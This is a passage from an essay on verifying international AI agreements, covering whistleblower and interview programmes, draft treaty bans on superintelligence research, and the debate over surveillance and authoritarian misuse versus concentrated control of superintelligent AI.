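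Methods that rely on people could start much sooner than the technical ones. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought states could probably evade chip-based checks until researchers solved several hard problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as feasible within a year. It recommends guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and holding interviews on neutral ground.

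Setting up such a programme may take less than a year, but frank answers are harder to get. In Iraq, interviews abroad were offered, but none had taken place by the 2003 invasion. An early agreement on AI might therefore have to rely heavily on people while offering them little real protection.

### Limits on researchers

Draft treaties on AI differ in how much they focus on people. The preamble to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) supports efforts to safeguard the production and trade of AI hardware, and to monitor it without invading privacy. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues combines chip controls with a ban on research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The draft would still allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

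Inspectors would check the research ban through interviews and whistleblowers, and by examining permitted training runs for new methods, which could be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also gather their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. If they are right, this group is probably no larger than the one the Pentagon's nuclear reliability programme covered in 1990.

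The two groups are similar in size, but a sailor who loses certification can no longer reach the missiles, while a researcher whom the treaty bars from a subject still has the skill, as Mahmood did after he retired, and probably a computer. New students would also keep joining the group of researchers. Someone would have to decide which papers and experiments counted as dangerous, and the Dutch government dropped its broad plan for screening researchers partly because it could not find enough experts to make such judgements.

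Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they defend theirs because restricting a small group of specialists now might spare the public from surveillance later. They argue that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and controlling data centres will not be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Buterin raised the same concern in 2023, when he wrote that only a powerful world government could stop every small group working on its own chips.

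Another objection to the draft is that it would help authoritarian governments, and Scher and colleagues concede that rulers could misuse a system for tracking researchers and monitoring data centres. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligent AI, which would be a far greater concentration of power. They also suggest limiting each authority's scope and requiring several countries to share control.

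This reply is strong if superintelligence is likely soon and its makers can control it. It is much weaker for anyone who doubts either, because the tracking would begin at once and the danger it is meant to prevent might never arrive. The limits on scope would also have to last as long as the treaty, perhaps for decades. In the 1970s, opponents of plutonium fuel doubted that legal limits on surveillance would survive even one serious theft.
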